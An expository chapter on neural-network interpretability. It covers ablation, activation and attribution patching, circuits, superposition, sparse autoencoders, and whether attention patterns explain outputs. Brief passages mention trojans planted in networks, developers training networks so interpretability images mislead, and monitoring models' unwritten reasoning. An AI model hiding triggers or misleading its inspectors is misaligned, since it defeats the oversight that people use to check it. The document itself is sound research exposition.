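Researchers can also synthesise an input. They start with something like random noise and repeatedly change it in the direction that increases

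a(x) − λR(x)

where a(x) is the component's activation, R(x) penalises unnatural inputs, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For the burden neuron, this procedure would raise the debt and the missed payments and leave the years in the job alone, because changing them does nothing to the neuron. It therefore tests what the neuron depends on instead of relying on which inputs happen to occur together.

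The resulting images can still be hard to read. Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that natural examples may help people more than synthesised images do, and that current synthesis methods are not good at finding *trojans*, which are hidden triggers planted in a network. A developer can also train a network so that its synthesised images are misleading.

### What follows when it activates

For a neuron in a language model, the immediate effect has a simple form. The model keeps a running total, the *residual stream*, to which each layer adds its results. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap describe what a neuron adds to it:

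contribution = a(x) × w

The activation a(x) varies with the input, while the vector w stays fixed after training. Researchers can convert w into scores for the tokens in the model's vocabulary, using the same step that turns the final residual stream into an output. This technique, the *logit lens*, would show that a neuron promotes the token "John". It measures only a neuron's direct effect on the output, and many neurons influence the output mostly through later layers.

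Measuring the whole effect requires an intervention. In an ablation, the researcher replaces the component's activation with a fixed value, often zero or its average over a dataset, and runs the rest of the network as usual. In *activation patching*, the replacement is the component's activation on a different input. In both cases

effect = f(x) − f(x with a set to a′)

where a′ is the replacement. The table shows what happens to applicant A in the loan network. It assumes an average burden of 1 across all applicants.

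| Intervention | Burden | Tenure | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0 | −2 | Refuse |
| Ablate burden with zero | 0 | 0 | 1 | Lend |
| Ablate burden with its average | 1 | 0 | 0 | Refuse |
| Patch in burden from applicant B | 0 | 0 | 1 | Lend |
| Patch in tenure from applicant B | 3 | 2 | 0 | Refuse |

The two ablations lead to opposite decisions, so researchers have to state the replacement value, much as users of attribution have to state the baseline. An average is often safer than zero, because some components never output zero in normal use and later layers may behave oddly when they receive it.

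Patching is more specific. In an example from Sharkey and colleagues, a language model completes "The capital of France is". A researcher copies activations into this run from a run on "The capital of Italy is" and checks whether the answer changes from Paris to Rome. A component that causes the change carries information about the country. The experiment shows nothing about components that do the same thing in both runs, such as any that determine that the answer should be a city.

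A component can also matter even if removing it changes nothing. This happens when two components can each produce an output alone, like the two grounds for refusal at the OR bank. Researchers can remove several components together, or patch only the connection between two of them (*path patching*), but each experiment requires another run of the network. For a large model with millions of components, they often have to use gradients to approximate the results.

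### Curve detectors in an image network

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network that classifies photographs. Olah and colleagues studied it in a series of articles that began in 2020 with *Zoom In*. *Zoom In* claimed that networks consist of meaningful features connected into circuits, and called its claims deliberately speculative. A companion article, *Curve Detectors*, used neurons that seemed to respond to curves as a test case. Curves were suitable because researchers widely agreed that the first layer of such networks often detects edges, curves are only a modest step beyond edges, and artificial curves are easy to draw for experiments.

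Kästner and Crook describe how the team first synthesised images for the neurons in the first five convolutional layers and sorted the neurons into families, such as lines, colour contrasts and curves. The team then checked that the curve neurons also responded to curves in natural photographs. The neurons might still have been responding only to a few particular curved objects, so the team drew artificial curves with different fills and colours. The neurons responded to these too.

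They then followed the weights backwards to see how earlier neurons contributed. Simple edge filters feed into rough line detectors, which feed into detectors for lines and early curves, and these combine into the final curve detectors. Many of the neurons are rotated copies of one another, so one description can cover a whole family. The circuit contains about 50,000 weights, but they could describe its algorithm in a few sentences.

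As a last test, one of the researchers built an artificial version of the curve detectors, setting the weights by hand from the description rather than copying the trained values. *Curve Circuits* (2021) reports that the artificial neurons approximate the trained ones across a range of curve sizes and orientations. Kästner and Crook call this a *severe test*, the philosopher Deborah Mayo's term for a test that a false hypothesis would probably fail. The term seems fair, because if the team had misunderstood how the weights produce the responses, their hand-set weights would be unlikely to produce such similar responses. But the match is only approximate, and curve detection is a small part of what an image classifier does.

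### Addition modulo 113

Curves are familiar to people, so it was fairly easy to guess what the neurons might be doing. A stranger example is a network that adds numbers *modulo* 113, which means it returns the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 60 + 70 gives 17. Attribution explains little here because both numbers always matter. Neel Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered a small transformer (the type of network behind most language models) that had learned this task, and reported in 2023 that it used trigonometry. Sharkey and colleagues treat this result as a warning against assuming that networks solve problems the way people do.

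The method places the numbers on a circle. Adding a number means turning by an angle, and a full turn brings the total back to the start, which takes care of subtracting 113. With w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k, the *frequency*, the network does the following:

1. It represents the inputs a and b by cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. It multiplies and combines these values to get the cosine and sine of the sum:
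   - cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
   - sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
3. It scores each possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which equals cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc).

The score in step 3 is 1 when c is correct. With a single frequency, though, wrong answers can score almost as high. For 60 + 70 and k = 1, the correct answer 17 scores 1 and its neighbour 18 scores 0.998. The network widens the gap by adding the scores for five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). With equal weights, 17 scores 5 and 18 scores about −1.97.

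Nanda and colleagues then used ablations to check that the network depended on these calculations. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output made the predictions clearly worse, while removing any other frequency made little difference. Removing everything except the five improved the predictions, which suggests that the rest was mostly noise. When they removed the directions for all five from the neurons' activations, the network did worse than random guessing.

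Few functional explanations are this complete, but the network was tiny and its task had an exact mathematical definition. Sharkey and colleagues warn that concentrating on toy models could encourage methods that fail on realistic ones.

### Testing whether an algorithm matches the network

Ablations show that a network needs a component, but they do not always show what the component represents. For example, a network that adds three numbers could calculate a + b and then add c, or calculate b + c and then add a. Both algorithms give the same output for every input, so no test of outputs can distinguish them, and the axiom of implementation invariance requires identical attributions for both.

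An *interchange intervention* can distinguish them. The researcher guesses that a component stores a + b. They run the network on a base input, say (1, 2, 3), but replace the component's activation with the one it has on a source input, say (4, 5, 7). If the guess is right, the network adds 9 to the original 3 and returns 12. If the component actually stores b + c, the network adds 12 to the original 1 and returns 13.

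Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed this idea into a general theory. An algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of a network if interventions on the algorithm's variables have the same results as the matching interventions on the network's components. For one variable X and the component V that is supposed to store it, the condition is

N(b; V ← V(s)) = A(b; X ← X(s))

Here N is the network, A is the algorithm, b is the base input and s is the source input. The arrow means "replace with the value from the source input". The equation should hold for every pair of inputs and for every variable in the algorithm, including when the researcher replaces several variables at once. There are too many pairs to test them all, so researchers test a sample and report how often the two sides match.

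Kästner and Crook find this approach particularly promising because it rigorously tests hypotheses about components. Researchers still have to think of an algorithm and know where to look for its variables. If a variable's value is spread over many neurons, a method such as *distributed alignment search* uses the results of interventions to learn which combination of neurons carries it. Sharkey and colleagues observe that work based on theories of causality has not yet produced an agreed set of components for dividing a network.

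### Why one neuron may respond to several things

Dividing a network into neurons worked for many of the curve detectors, but other neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. One such neuron responds to cats, foxes and cars. The most influential explanation is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a layer can represent more internal features than it has neurons if only a few of those features are present at a time.

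Suppose a layer has two neurons and must represent three internal features. It can assign each one a direction, spaced 120 degrees apart (for simplicity, the activations here may be negative):

- dog: (1, 0)
- car: (−0.5, 0.87)
- boat: (−0.5, −0.87)

An image of a car produces the activations (−0.5, 0.87). A later layer can measure how much of each feature is present by multiplying each activation by the matching number in the feature's direction, adding the products, and setting negative totals to zero. The result is 1 for the car and 0 for the dog and the boat. If the image contains both a dog and a car, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the later layer measures each at only half strength. The arrangement therefore works well if the features rarely occur together. The first neuron's activation changes for dogs, cars and boats.

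*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. If a layer of two neurons represents two features in the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), both neurons respond to both features, even though there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If the internal features are directions, researchers need a way to find them. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Given the activations x, it calculates

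f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_pre

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The first line, the *encoder*, produces a long list f of strengths, one for each learned internal feature. The second line, the *decoder*, multiplies each strength by that feature's direction, which is a column of W_dec, and adds the results to get a reconstruction x̂. The weights W_enc and W_dec and the constants b_pre and b_enc are all learned. A common version of the training minimises

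‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|

so that the reconstruction is close to the original and most strengths are zero. The value of λ decides how much the second aim matters.

An ideal SAE for the layer with two neurons would learn the directions for dogs, cars and boats. For the image of a car, it would return the strengths 0, 1 and 0 and reconstruct the activations exactly. For the image with both a dog and a car, it would return 0.5, 0.5 and 0 if its encoder and decoder used the same directions and no constants. The reconstruction would then be (0.25, 0.43), half the original activations.

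SAEs have found features that studies of single neurons missed. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, used SAEs to find additional curve detectors that filled gaps left by the known ones. The SAEs also split some polysemantic neurons into parts that were easier to interpret.

In practice, reconstructions have errors, which can be large. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from an SAE with 16 million learned features, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with about 10% of GPT-4's computing power. A larger SAE would make smaller errors, but in the extreme it would have a separate "feature" for every example, which would explain nothing.

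The features an SAE finds also depend on the data used to train it. SAEs trained on general text mostly lacked a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat transcripts had one. This is a problem if the aim is to find the units that the network itself uses. Even a perfect list of internal features would describe only the activations and would not explain how the network's weights calculate one feature from another. Some SAEs have also failed tests of whether their features reflect what a model learned.

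### The return to single neurons

In 2026 several research groups argued that the field had given up on neurons too soon. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared neurons with SAE features as building blocks for circuits in Llama 3.1 8B. The task was to choose the right form of a verb, such as "are" rather than "is" after "The parents". They scored a circuit C by

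[m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

where m is the difference between the logits for the right and wrong verb forms. M is the full model, C is the model with everything outside the circuit ablated, and ∅ is the model with all the candidate components ablated. The score should be near 1. If the researchers ablate the circuit instead and keep the rest, the same formula should give a result near 0.

About 200 neurons came close to both targets, so circuits of neurons could be roughly as small as circuits of SAE features. SAEs had done better in earlier comparisons partly because those comparisons measured the combined output of a layer's neurons rather than each neuron's own activation. Measuring individual activations made the neuron circuits about 100 times smaller, even before a better method for selecting neurons closed the remaining gap.

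*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Nick Cammarata, goes much further. Cammarata had worked on the curve detectors and helped find the circuit that first popularised superposition. In that circuit, a car feature seemed to spread across unrelated dog neurons, and he and Olah assumed that later neurons would recover the car from them. Cammarata now says that no later neuron does so, and that they misread the evidence. He attributes InceptionV1's confusing final layer to its architecture. In versions with modern improvements, but the same size and training data, he finds 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret.

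Cammarata estimates that, counting positive and negative activations separately, about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job and another 7% or so have two related jobs. In his account, many apparent mixtures result from a neuron gradually extending its role. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself". Whether this is one job or two is debatable, and Cammarata admits that his percentages depend on such choices. He calls the essay a working hypothesis.

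In November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper that Cammarata co-wrote, provided more systematic evidence from a mixture-of-experts model. Ablating the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the model's expert blocks raised its prediction error (its *loss*) by only 2.9%. AI agents also wrote short descriptions of neurons. Using these descriptions, another model was 95% accurate at telling passages that activate a neuron from random text. That is a fairly easy comparison, and the paper acknowledges that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

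Shone and Dunlap, in work for Anthropic's fellowship programme, looked at what neurons contribute as well as what activates them. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron could still contribute one concept in one sentence and an unrelated one in the next, but the researcher would have a readable contribution to study in each case.

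*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested how far the results about weak activations extend. In 23 open models, the share of neurons needed to stay within the same 2.9% limit fell as models grew, but the absolute number rose. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed about 14,000 neurons for each token and the largest about 286,000. So even if most neurons are easy to describe individually, explaining everything a large model does with one token would involve far more of them than the 200 in a circuit for verb agreement.

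An older paper, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, found that in AlexNet, an early image network, combinations of neurons gave more accurate and more understandable explanations than individual neurons did. Cammarata's argument about architecture might explain this, but nobody has shown that it does. For language models, the new results are good reason to try individual neurons first, since neurons need no extra training and have no reconstruction error. The results do not rule out that some internal features exist only as combinations of neurons.

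### The cost of functional explanations

Functional work takes technical expertise, money and a lot of time. A team of researchers needed several articles to explain the curve detectors, which are a small part of one image classifier. Using SAEs takes further resources because each layer needs a separate one, usually with more parameters than the layer itself.

Kästner and Crook answer several objections about how much work this takes. They do not think anyone needs to examine all of a model's billions of weights, because the same patterns recur in many places, as the rotated curve detectors do. They also expect that software could do part of the work, and AI agents now write descriptions of neurons. Another objection is that new models appear faster than anyone can explain them. Kästner and Crook reply that the effort may be worthwhile if high-stakes systems would otherwise be unsafe to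 use, and that findings about one language model may apply to others. They also see some benefit in slowness, because requiring high-stakes systems to be explained before they are used would give policymakers time to catch up.

Some critics add that neuroscientists still cannot explain the brain after decades of work. Kästner and Crook reply that AI researchers are in a much better position because they know every weight and can repeat any experiment exactly. This is a good reason to expect more progress than in neuroscience, though not necessarily enough progress to explain a whole model.

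Distributed computation is harder to explain. Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that internal features can be spread across several attention heads or layers, but standard SAEs cover only one place in one layer. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons generally represented related concepts, so the computation was still interpretable, but describing any one of them would have explained little.

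Partial coverage also weakens the safety argument. An account of the curve circuit cannot show that the rest of the network is free of dangerous flaws, and Kästner and Crook's case depends on understanding how the whole system works. They reply that a partial or fairly abstract account can still be useful. That is surely true of CLIP, where knowing about a few neurons was enough to anticipate a whole class of mistakes.

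Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to decompose models completely and describe how the parts interact. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026), the team has shifted substantially over the past year towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey attributes the change largely to urgent needs, such as investigating why models have misbehaved and monitoring reasoning that they do not write down.

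## Whether attention patterns explain an output

An *attention pattern* is the set of weights that determine how much an attention head draws from each position in a text. It belongs to a component inside the network, but people usually display it as highlighted words, like a saliency map, and treat the brightest words as the reasons for the output. This takes little extra computation, because the network already calculates the weights. Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether the pattern explains the output at all, and part of the answer follows from how a head works.

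### Queries, keys and values

An attention head adds information from other positions in a text to the position that the model is processing. It works in four steps:

1. The head computes a list of numbers called a *query* from the current position i, and another called a *key* from each position j that it can draw on.
2. It scores each position by multiplying the matching entries of query and key and adding the products. With d entries in a key, the score is sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d.
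3. A function called *softmax* turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1: αᵢⱼ = e^(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ e^(sᵢₘ).
4. The head computes a *value* from each position, and an *output matrix* converts it into a vector f(xⱼ) that fits the residual stream. The head's output is the weighted sum yᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ).

Queries and keys set the weights α that make up the attention pattern, while values and the output matrix set what the head moves. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) studies these two parts of the head separately, in small transformers that have only attention layers. Separating them explains some odd mistakes. A single head that makes both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" more likely must also make "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" more likely, because it moves the same information from "keep" whether the current word is "in" or "at".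 The attention pattern would show only that the head attends to "keep" from both words.

### A large weight can add very little

Suppose a head draws on two positions in a negative film review, the opening token and the word "waste":

| Position | Score | Weight | Length of the vector f(x) | Weight × length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening token | 2.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| "waste" | 0 | 0.1 | 5 | 0.5 |

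The opening token gets nine times the weight, but "waste" adds more than five times as much to the head's output.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, also found that a token in BERT can receive a large attention weight but contribute little. Earlier research had shown that BERT's heads put very large weights on the end-of-passage separator token, and that changing those weights hardly affected the model's predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues measured the length of each weighted vector in 992 text sequences from Wikipedia and found that the separator contributed little. Its vectors before weighting tended to be short where its weights were large (a rank correlation of −0.69). For ordinary words the correlation was close to zero. BERT also gave common words shorter vectors than rare ones, a difference that the weights alone don't show.

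Weighted length better measures what a head adds, but it still doesn't measure the effect on the output. A long vector may point in a direction that later components don't use, or another head may cancel it by adding the opposite vector.

### Attention is not explanation

The best-known attack on attention patterns concerned models much simpler than today's. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, mainly studied recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and produce a vector hₜ for each word. A single attention layer then combined the vectors, and the prediction followed almost directly:

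ŷ = σ(θ · Σₜ αₜhₜ)

Here θ contains learned weights and σ converts the result into a probability. This setting seems well suited to interpreting attention as importance, because few operations separate the attention weights from the output.

Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should roughly agree with other measures of importance. They ranked the words in each text by attention and by gradient, and compared the rankings using a correlation that is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation averaged about 0.44 for film reviews. For newsgroup posts about baseball or hockey it was 0.07 in one class and 0.21 in the other, and for one question-answering task it was −0.02. Scores from removing one word at a time also agreed only weakly with attention, but better with the gradients.

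When the researchers replaced the recurrent network with one that processed every word separately, the correlations with gradients rose to between 0.50 and 0.79. This is probably because a recurrent network mixes context into each vector. The vector at "waste" also carries information about the surrounding words, so the weight on that position doesn't apply to "waste" alone.

Jain and Wallace also expected different attention weights to lead to a different prediction. To test this, they changed only the attention weights and kept the rest of the network fixed. In one review, the original weights highlighted "waste", and the model gave a 1% probability that the review was positive. It gave the same probability when the weights highlighted "was" instead. Randomly shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of 0.006.

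They then searched for the most different pattern that would leave the prediction almost unchanged:

maximise JSD(α̃, α) while |ỹ − ŷ| ≤ 0.01

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how far apart two sets of weights are, from 0 to about 0.69. The search often found weights whose divergence from the originals was close to the maximum. This may be because the recurrent layer had already spread the information from "waste" to many positions, so it hardly mattered which of them the attention layer used. In hospital records of patients with diabetes, however, changing the weights did change the prediction, perhaps because a few words carried most of the evidence.

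### Attention is not not explanation

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the comparison with gradients convincing but objected to the alternative patterns. A trained network computes its attention weights with the same parameters for every text, whereas Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights for each text separately. Nobody had shown that any model would produce such patterns. They were also easy to find, since an average film review had 179 weights to adjust and only one output to preserve. Even if other patterns preserve the output, the original pattern might still be *an* explanation, though not the only one.

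Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests of their own:

- **Equal weights.** They forced the attention layer to weight every position equally. On two news tasks the model did almost as well as before, so they dropped those tasks: attention cannot explain much where the model does not need it.
- **Random seeds.** They trained the same network eight times from different starting points, to see how much patterns vary anyway. The patterns were stable for short sentences from film reviews, but varied widely for records without diabetes.
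- **Guiding a simpler model.** They gave the learned weights to a model that sees each word without its context, and checked whether they helped.
- **A trained adversary.** They trained a second network to match the first one's predictions while producing different patterns on all the texts.

The table gives the F1 scores from these tests. F1 is a measure of accuracy whose maximum is 1.

| Task | Full model, learned weights | Full model, equal weights | Simple model, equal weights | Simple model, learned weights from full model | Simple model, adversary's weights |
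|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
| Film review sentences | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |

The learned weights guided the simple model well on every task, while the adversary's weights guided it poorly on three of the four. The learned weights clearly contain information about which words matter for the task, but this doesn't show that the original model relied on those words. A film critic's list of important words might guide the simple model just as well without describing how any network works. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves describe the result as a measure of importance that does not depend on the model.

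On all four tasks, some adversarial networks matched the first model's accuracy with clearly different attention patterns (a JSD of 0.41 to 0.51), which partly confirmed the original complaint. These patterns differed less from the first model's than those found by the text-by-text search. The result means that accurate predictions are no evidence that a pattern is the right explanation. It does not refute the first model's pattern, because the two networks may work differently.

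The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the answer depends on whether someone wants a plausible or a faithful explanation, and warn against treating attention as the "one true, faithful interpretation" of a model.

Other researchers tried to improve the scores. Serrano and Smith removed words in order of importance to see how soon the model changed its decision. According to *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021), multiplying attention by its gradient gave a better order than attention alone. *Order in the Court* (2021) mentions that Bastings and Filippova asked why anyone should worry about the faithfulness of attention when saliency methods already exist. That is a good question for someone who only wants scores for the words, but it does not help someone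 who wants to know what a head does.

### Induction heads

Language models often repeat something from earlier in a text. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and the word "Mrs" comes up again, the model tends to predict "Dursley". Elhage and colleagues traced this behaviour to two heads in successive layers. Treating each word as one token, they work like this:

1. A *previous-token head* in the first layer draws on the position just before the current one. At "Dursley", it adds the information that the preceding word was "Mrs".
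2. An *induction head* in the second layer runs at the second "Mrs". Its query matches keys that carry the information "the preceding word was 'Mrs'", so it draws on "Dursley".
3. The induction head's values and output matrix raise the logit of whatever token it draws on, in this case "Dursley".

On a grid with current positions down the side and source positions along the top, the previous-token head's attention forms a line one step from the diagonal. When a passage repeats, the induction head's attention forms a parallel line further from the diagonal. When there is nothing to match, the induction head attends to the first token and adds almost nothing.

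The induction head's pattern shows which word the model copies, but not why the head attends to that word. The head does so because of the first "Mrs", which may get hardly any of its attention weight. The previous-token head's pattern doesn't explain this on its own either, since it shows only that the head always attends to the previous position. Gradients may also give the first "Mrs" a low score because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, small changes to the key barely alter the weight when a head puts nearly all its weight on one position.

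Different mechanisms can also produce the same attention pattern. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports evidence that GPT-2 has a second way to produce the induction pattern. An earlier head finds the previous "Mrs" and copies its position number, and the induction head then uses that number to attend to the token after it.

Olsson and colleagues identified induction heads using repeated sequences of random tokens. To qualify, a head had to attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence and raise that token's logit. Random tokens make this a hard test because the model cannot rely on knowing which words usually go together.

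They then ablated heads and measured *in-context learning* as how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In small models with only attention layers, almost all in-context learning came from induction heads. Ablating these heads also greatly reduced it in small models that had layers of neurons, but interactions between neurons and heads made the exact share harder to determine. They did not ablate heads in the largest models. The main evidence for those models is that induction heads appeared in the same short stretch of training in which in-context learning suddenly improved, but something else could have caused both.

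Olsson and colleagues ran a further test by changing the architecture. One-layer models normally cannot form induction heads, because the mechanism needs one head to prepare keys for another. The change let each key mix in the key of the preceding token, which removed the need for the first head. One-layer models then developed in-context learning too.

The functional account also predicts mistakes. In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, "Mrs" is followed by "Dursley" twice before "Mrs Potter" appears. A model that copies the word that followed "Mrs" earlier should predict "Dursley" again, and models did become worse at predicting "Potter" as induction heads formed during training.

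The account is incomplete for large models. One induction head in a model with 13 billion parameters also helped with translation by drawing on the matching word in another language. It did not always raise the logit of the correct translation directly, and Olsson and colleagues guess that later layers process its output further.

### Attention sinks

Because a head's attention weights must add up to 1, the weight has to go somewhere even when no token is relevant. In most language models it goes to the first token, which is often just a marker for the start of the text. Researchers call this token an *attention sink*. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) found that the first token received 52% of all attention in GPT2-Medium. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites a measurement by Qiu and colleagues of 46.7% in a model with 15 billion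 parameters, and 83% in one of its layers.

*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the first token's value vectors are much shorter than those of other tokens, so even a very large attention weight on that token adds little to a head's output. Its key vectors are also short, but they point in nearly the same direction as the queries, which keeps the attention scores high. In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026), ablating the heads that put the most weight on the first token consistently had little effect.

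Removing the token itself, however, can make a language model's performance collapse, as can happen when software drops the first few tokens from memory to save space. The film review example suggests why. The opening token takes most of the attention weight but contributes almost nothing to the output. Because the weights must add up to 1, removing that token would raise the weight on "waste" from 0.1 to 1, and its contribution from 0.5 to 5.

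Researchers have not settled whether attention sinks always carry so little information. *BOS Summary* (November 2026), a paper on models that process images and text, cites both the view that sinks let a head have no effect and a recent analysis in which sinks carry information about the whole input.

Other recent studies found that attention did not track behaviour even for meaningful words. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined a model that was told not to use a certain word. Where the model was most inclined to use the word, the share of attention on it in the instructions was 0.011 when the model used it anyway and 0.012 when it avoided it. The share on "Do not" was 0.006 in both cases. These are averages over heads and layers, so they could hide a few heads that behaved differently.

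*Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) compared five kinds of text inserted to help a struggling model. The kind that drew the most attention had no effect on behaviour, and the only kind that worked drew less. The study used 36 matched cases and measurements from a single layer, so it is weak evidence about models in general, but the mechanics of attention would lead us to expect this sort of mismatch.

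### From a pattern to an explanation

Attention patterns are a good source of hypotheses. According to Sawant and Krejčí, they have revealed heads that detect acronyms and heads that associate pronouns with gender stereotypes. The patterns are easiest to interpret when heads act in isolation, as in a one-layer model without neurons, where each position still holds information only about its own token and place in the text. In deeper models, earlier layers can change a head's queries, keys and values.

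Suppose a bank uses a language model to read applicants' letters, and one head draws heavily on "divorced" just before the model recommends a refusal. The pattern establishes that this head gave that position a large weight. To find out whether the divorce had anything to do with the refusal, the bank's engineers would need to:

- multiply the weight by the length of the vector that the head moves;
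- check whether that vector makes a refusal more likely, either directly or through later layers;
- find out what the position contains, since earlier layers may have added information about debts mentioned in the same sentence;
- ablate the head, or patch in its activation from a copy of the letter that says "married", and see whether the recommendation changes.

If the recommendation stays the same, the divorce may still affect it, because another head could be moving the same information. The engineers can test this by changing the word in the letter. If the recommendation then changes, the model depends on the word, and they were looking at the wrong head or at only one of several.

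## Attribution applied to internal components

Changing a word in an applicant's letter and patching an attention head are the same kind of experiment. Because of such parallels, some researchers conclude that the contrast between attribution and the study of components is exaggerated.

### One set of techniques

*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) defines attribution as any function that assigns scores to parts of a system for a given output. The parts may be input features, training examples, or internal components. For all three, researchers obtain the scores by changing or removing parts, taking gradients, or fitting a weighted sum.

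| Technique | Input features | Training examples | Components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change or remove one part | Occlusion (cover part of an image) | Leave-one-out (retrain without one example) | Activation patching |
| Average over many sets of parts | SHAP | Data Shapley | Neuron Shapley |
| Gradients | Gradient times input | Influence functions | Attribution patching |
| Fit a weighted sum | LIME | Datamodels | COAR |

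The last row shows a close parallel. COAR scores components the way LIME scores words, and the sum of its scores predicts the effect of ablating several components.

Zhang, Han and colleagues consider the objection that the three fields have done well separately and may continue to do so. They reply that a method in one column of their table often suggests a missing method in another. They concede that their scheme leaves out some methods, including sparse autoencoders. This omission matters more than they allow, because a sparse autoencoder finds the units that component attribution would then score. The table starts from a list of parts, and much of the disagreement among researchers about the inside of a network is over what belongs on that list.

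### Explanations as answers to causal questions

*Position: Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise* (Karimi, 2026) sorts explanation methods by six questions: two about the data, two about how the model and its internal mechanisms work, and two about why the model made a decision and what would have changed it. Karimi makes the broader claim that all six have correct answers and that a *structural causal model* supplies them. Such a model consists of variables, an equation that determines each variable from its causes, and probabilities for whatever comes from outside the model. The formulas for burden, tenure and score are the equations of a small structural causal model.

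Karimi proves that the true causal model is sufficient to answer all six questions, and that any other model gets at least one of them wrong. The second result is weaker than it sounds, because it follows almost immediately from how Karimi sets up the problem. Karimi defines a correct answer as one that matches the true model, and assumes that any two different causal models disagree on at least one question. Karimi denies that this is a tautology and presents it as an ideal to approximate. That seems a fair use for it, but it is not evidence that existing methods come close.

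Anyone with a trained network's weights can write down every equation in its computation, so the true causal model of that computation is already available. Karimi calls mechanistic interpretability a case of "successful, exact causal discovery on a model's computation graph", but adds that people cannot follow billions of variables and need more abstract ones. Answering an applicant who asks why most successful applicants are men requires a causal model of the world, which the weights do not contain.

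Karimi also grants that saliency maps may be enough for someone who only wants to detect patterns, biases or anomalies. So the causal view groups attribution and functional work together but doesn't make them interchangeable, because "why this decision?" and "how do the internal mechanisms work?" remain separate questions on the list of six.

### Attribution patching

Activation patching needs a separate run for each component. *Attribution patching* uses gradients to estimate every component's effect at once. This takes two forward passes and one backward pass, according to *AtP* (2024), a paper on a refined version of the method.

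Let a be a component's activation on the original input and a′ its activation on a contrasting input. M is the output as a function of that activation. The exact effect of patching is

Δ = M(a′) − M(a)

and the estimate is

Δ̂ = ∇M(a) · (a′ − a)

where ∇M(a) is the gradient of the output with respect to the activation. This is a *first-order* estimate, since it assumes that the output keeps changing at its initial rate all the way from a to a′. Apart from its sign, it is gradient times input with an activation in place of the input and the contrasting run as the baseline.

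The table shows it applied to applicant A, with values copied from applicant B. In the last two rows, the patched numbers are those inside the neurons, before the neurons replace negative values with zero.

| Value copied from B | For A | For B | Gradient | Estimated change in score | Exact change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burden | 3 | 0 | −1 | +3 | +3 |
| Tenure | 0 | 2 | 1 | +2 | +2 |
| 2d + m − 2 | 3 | −1 | −1 | +4 | +3 |
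| y − 3 | −2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | +2 |

The first two estimates are exact because the network only adds and subtracts after that point. The third is too large because the burden neuron stops responding once its sum falls below zero. The fourth misses the effect completely, for the same reason that A's years in the job had a gradient of zero at the input.

### When the estimate fails

In a large network, most of the error arises further downstream. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write it as

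Δ − Δ̂ = ½ δᵀHδ + smaller terms

where δ is a′ − a and H contains the second derivatives of the output, which measure how quickly the gradient itself changes. They found that this curvature depends mainly on how later layers respond to the patch. Corrections based only on the bend in the patched neuron's own function made the estimates worse.

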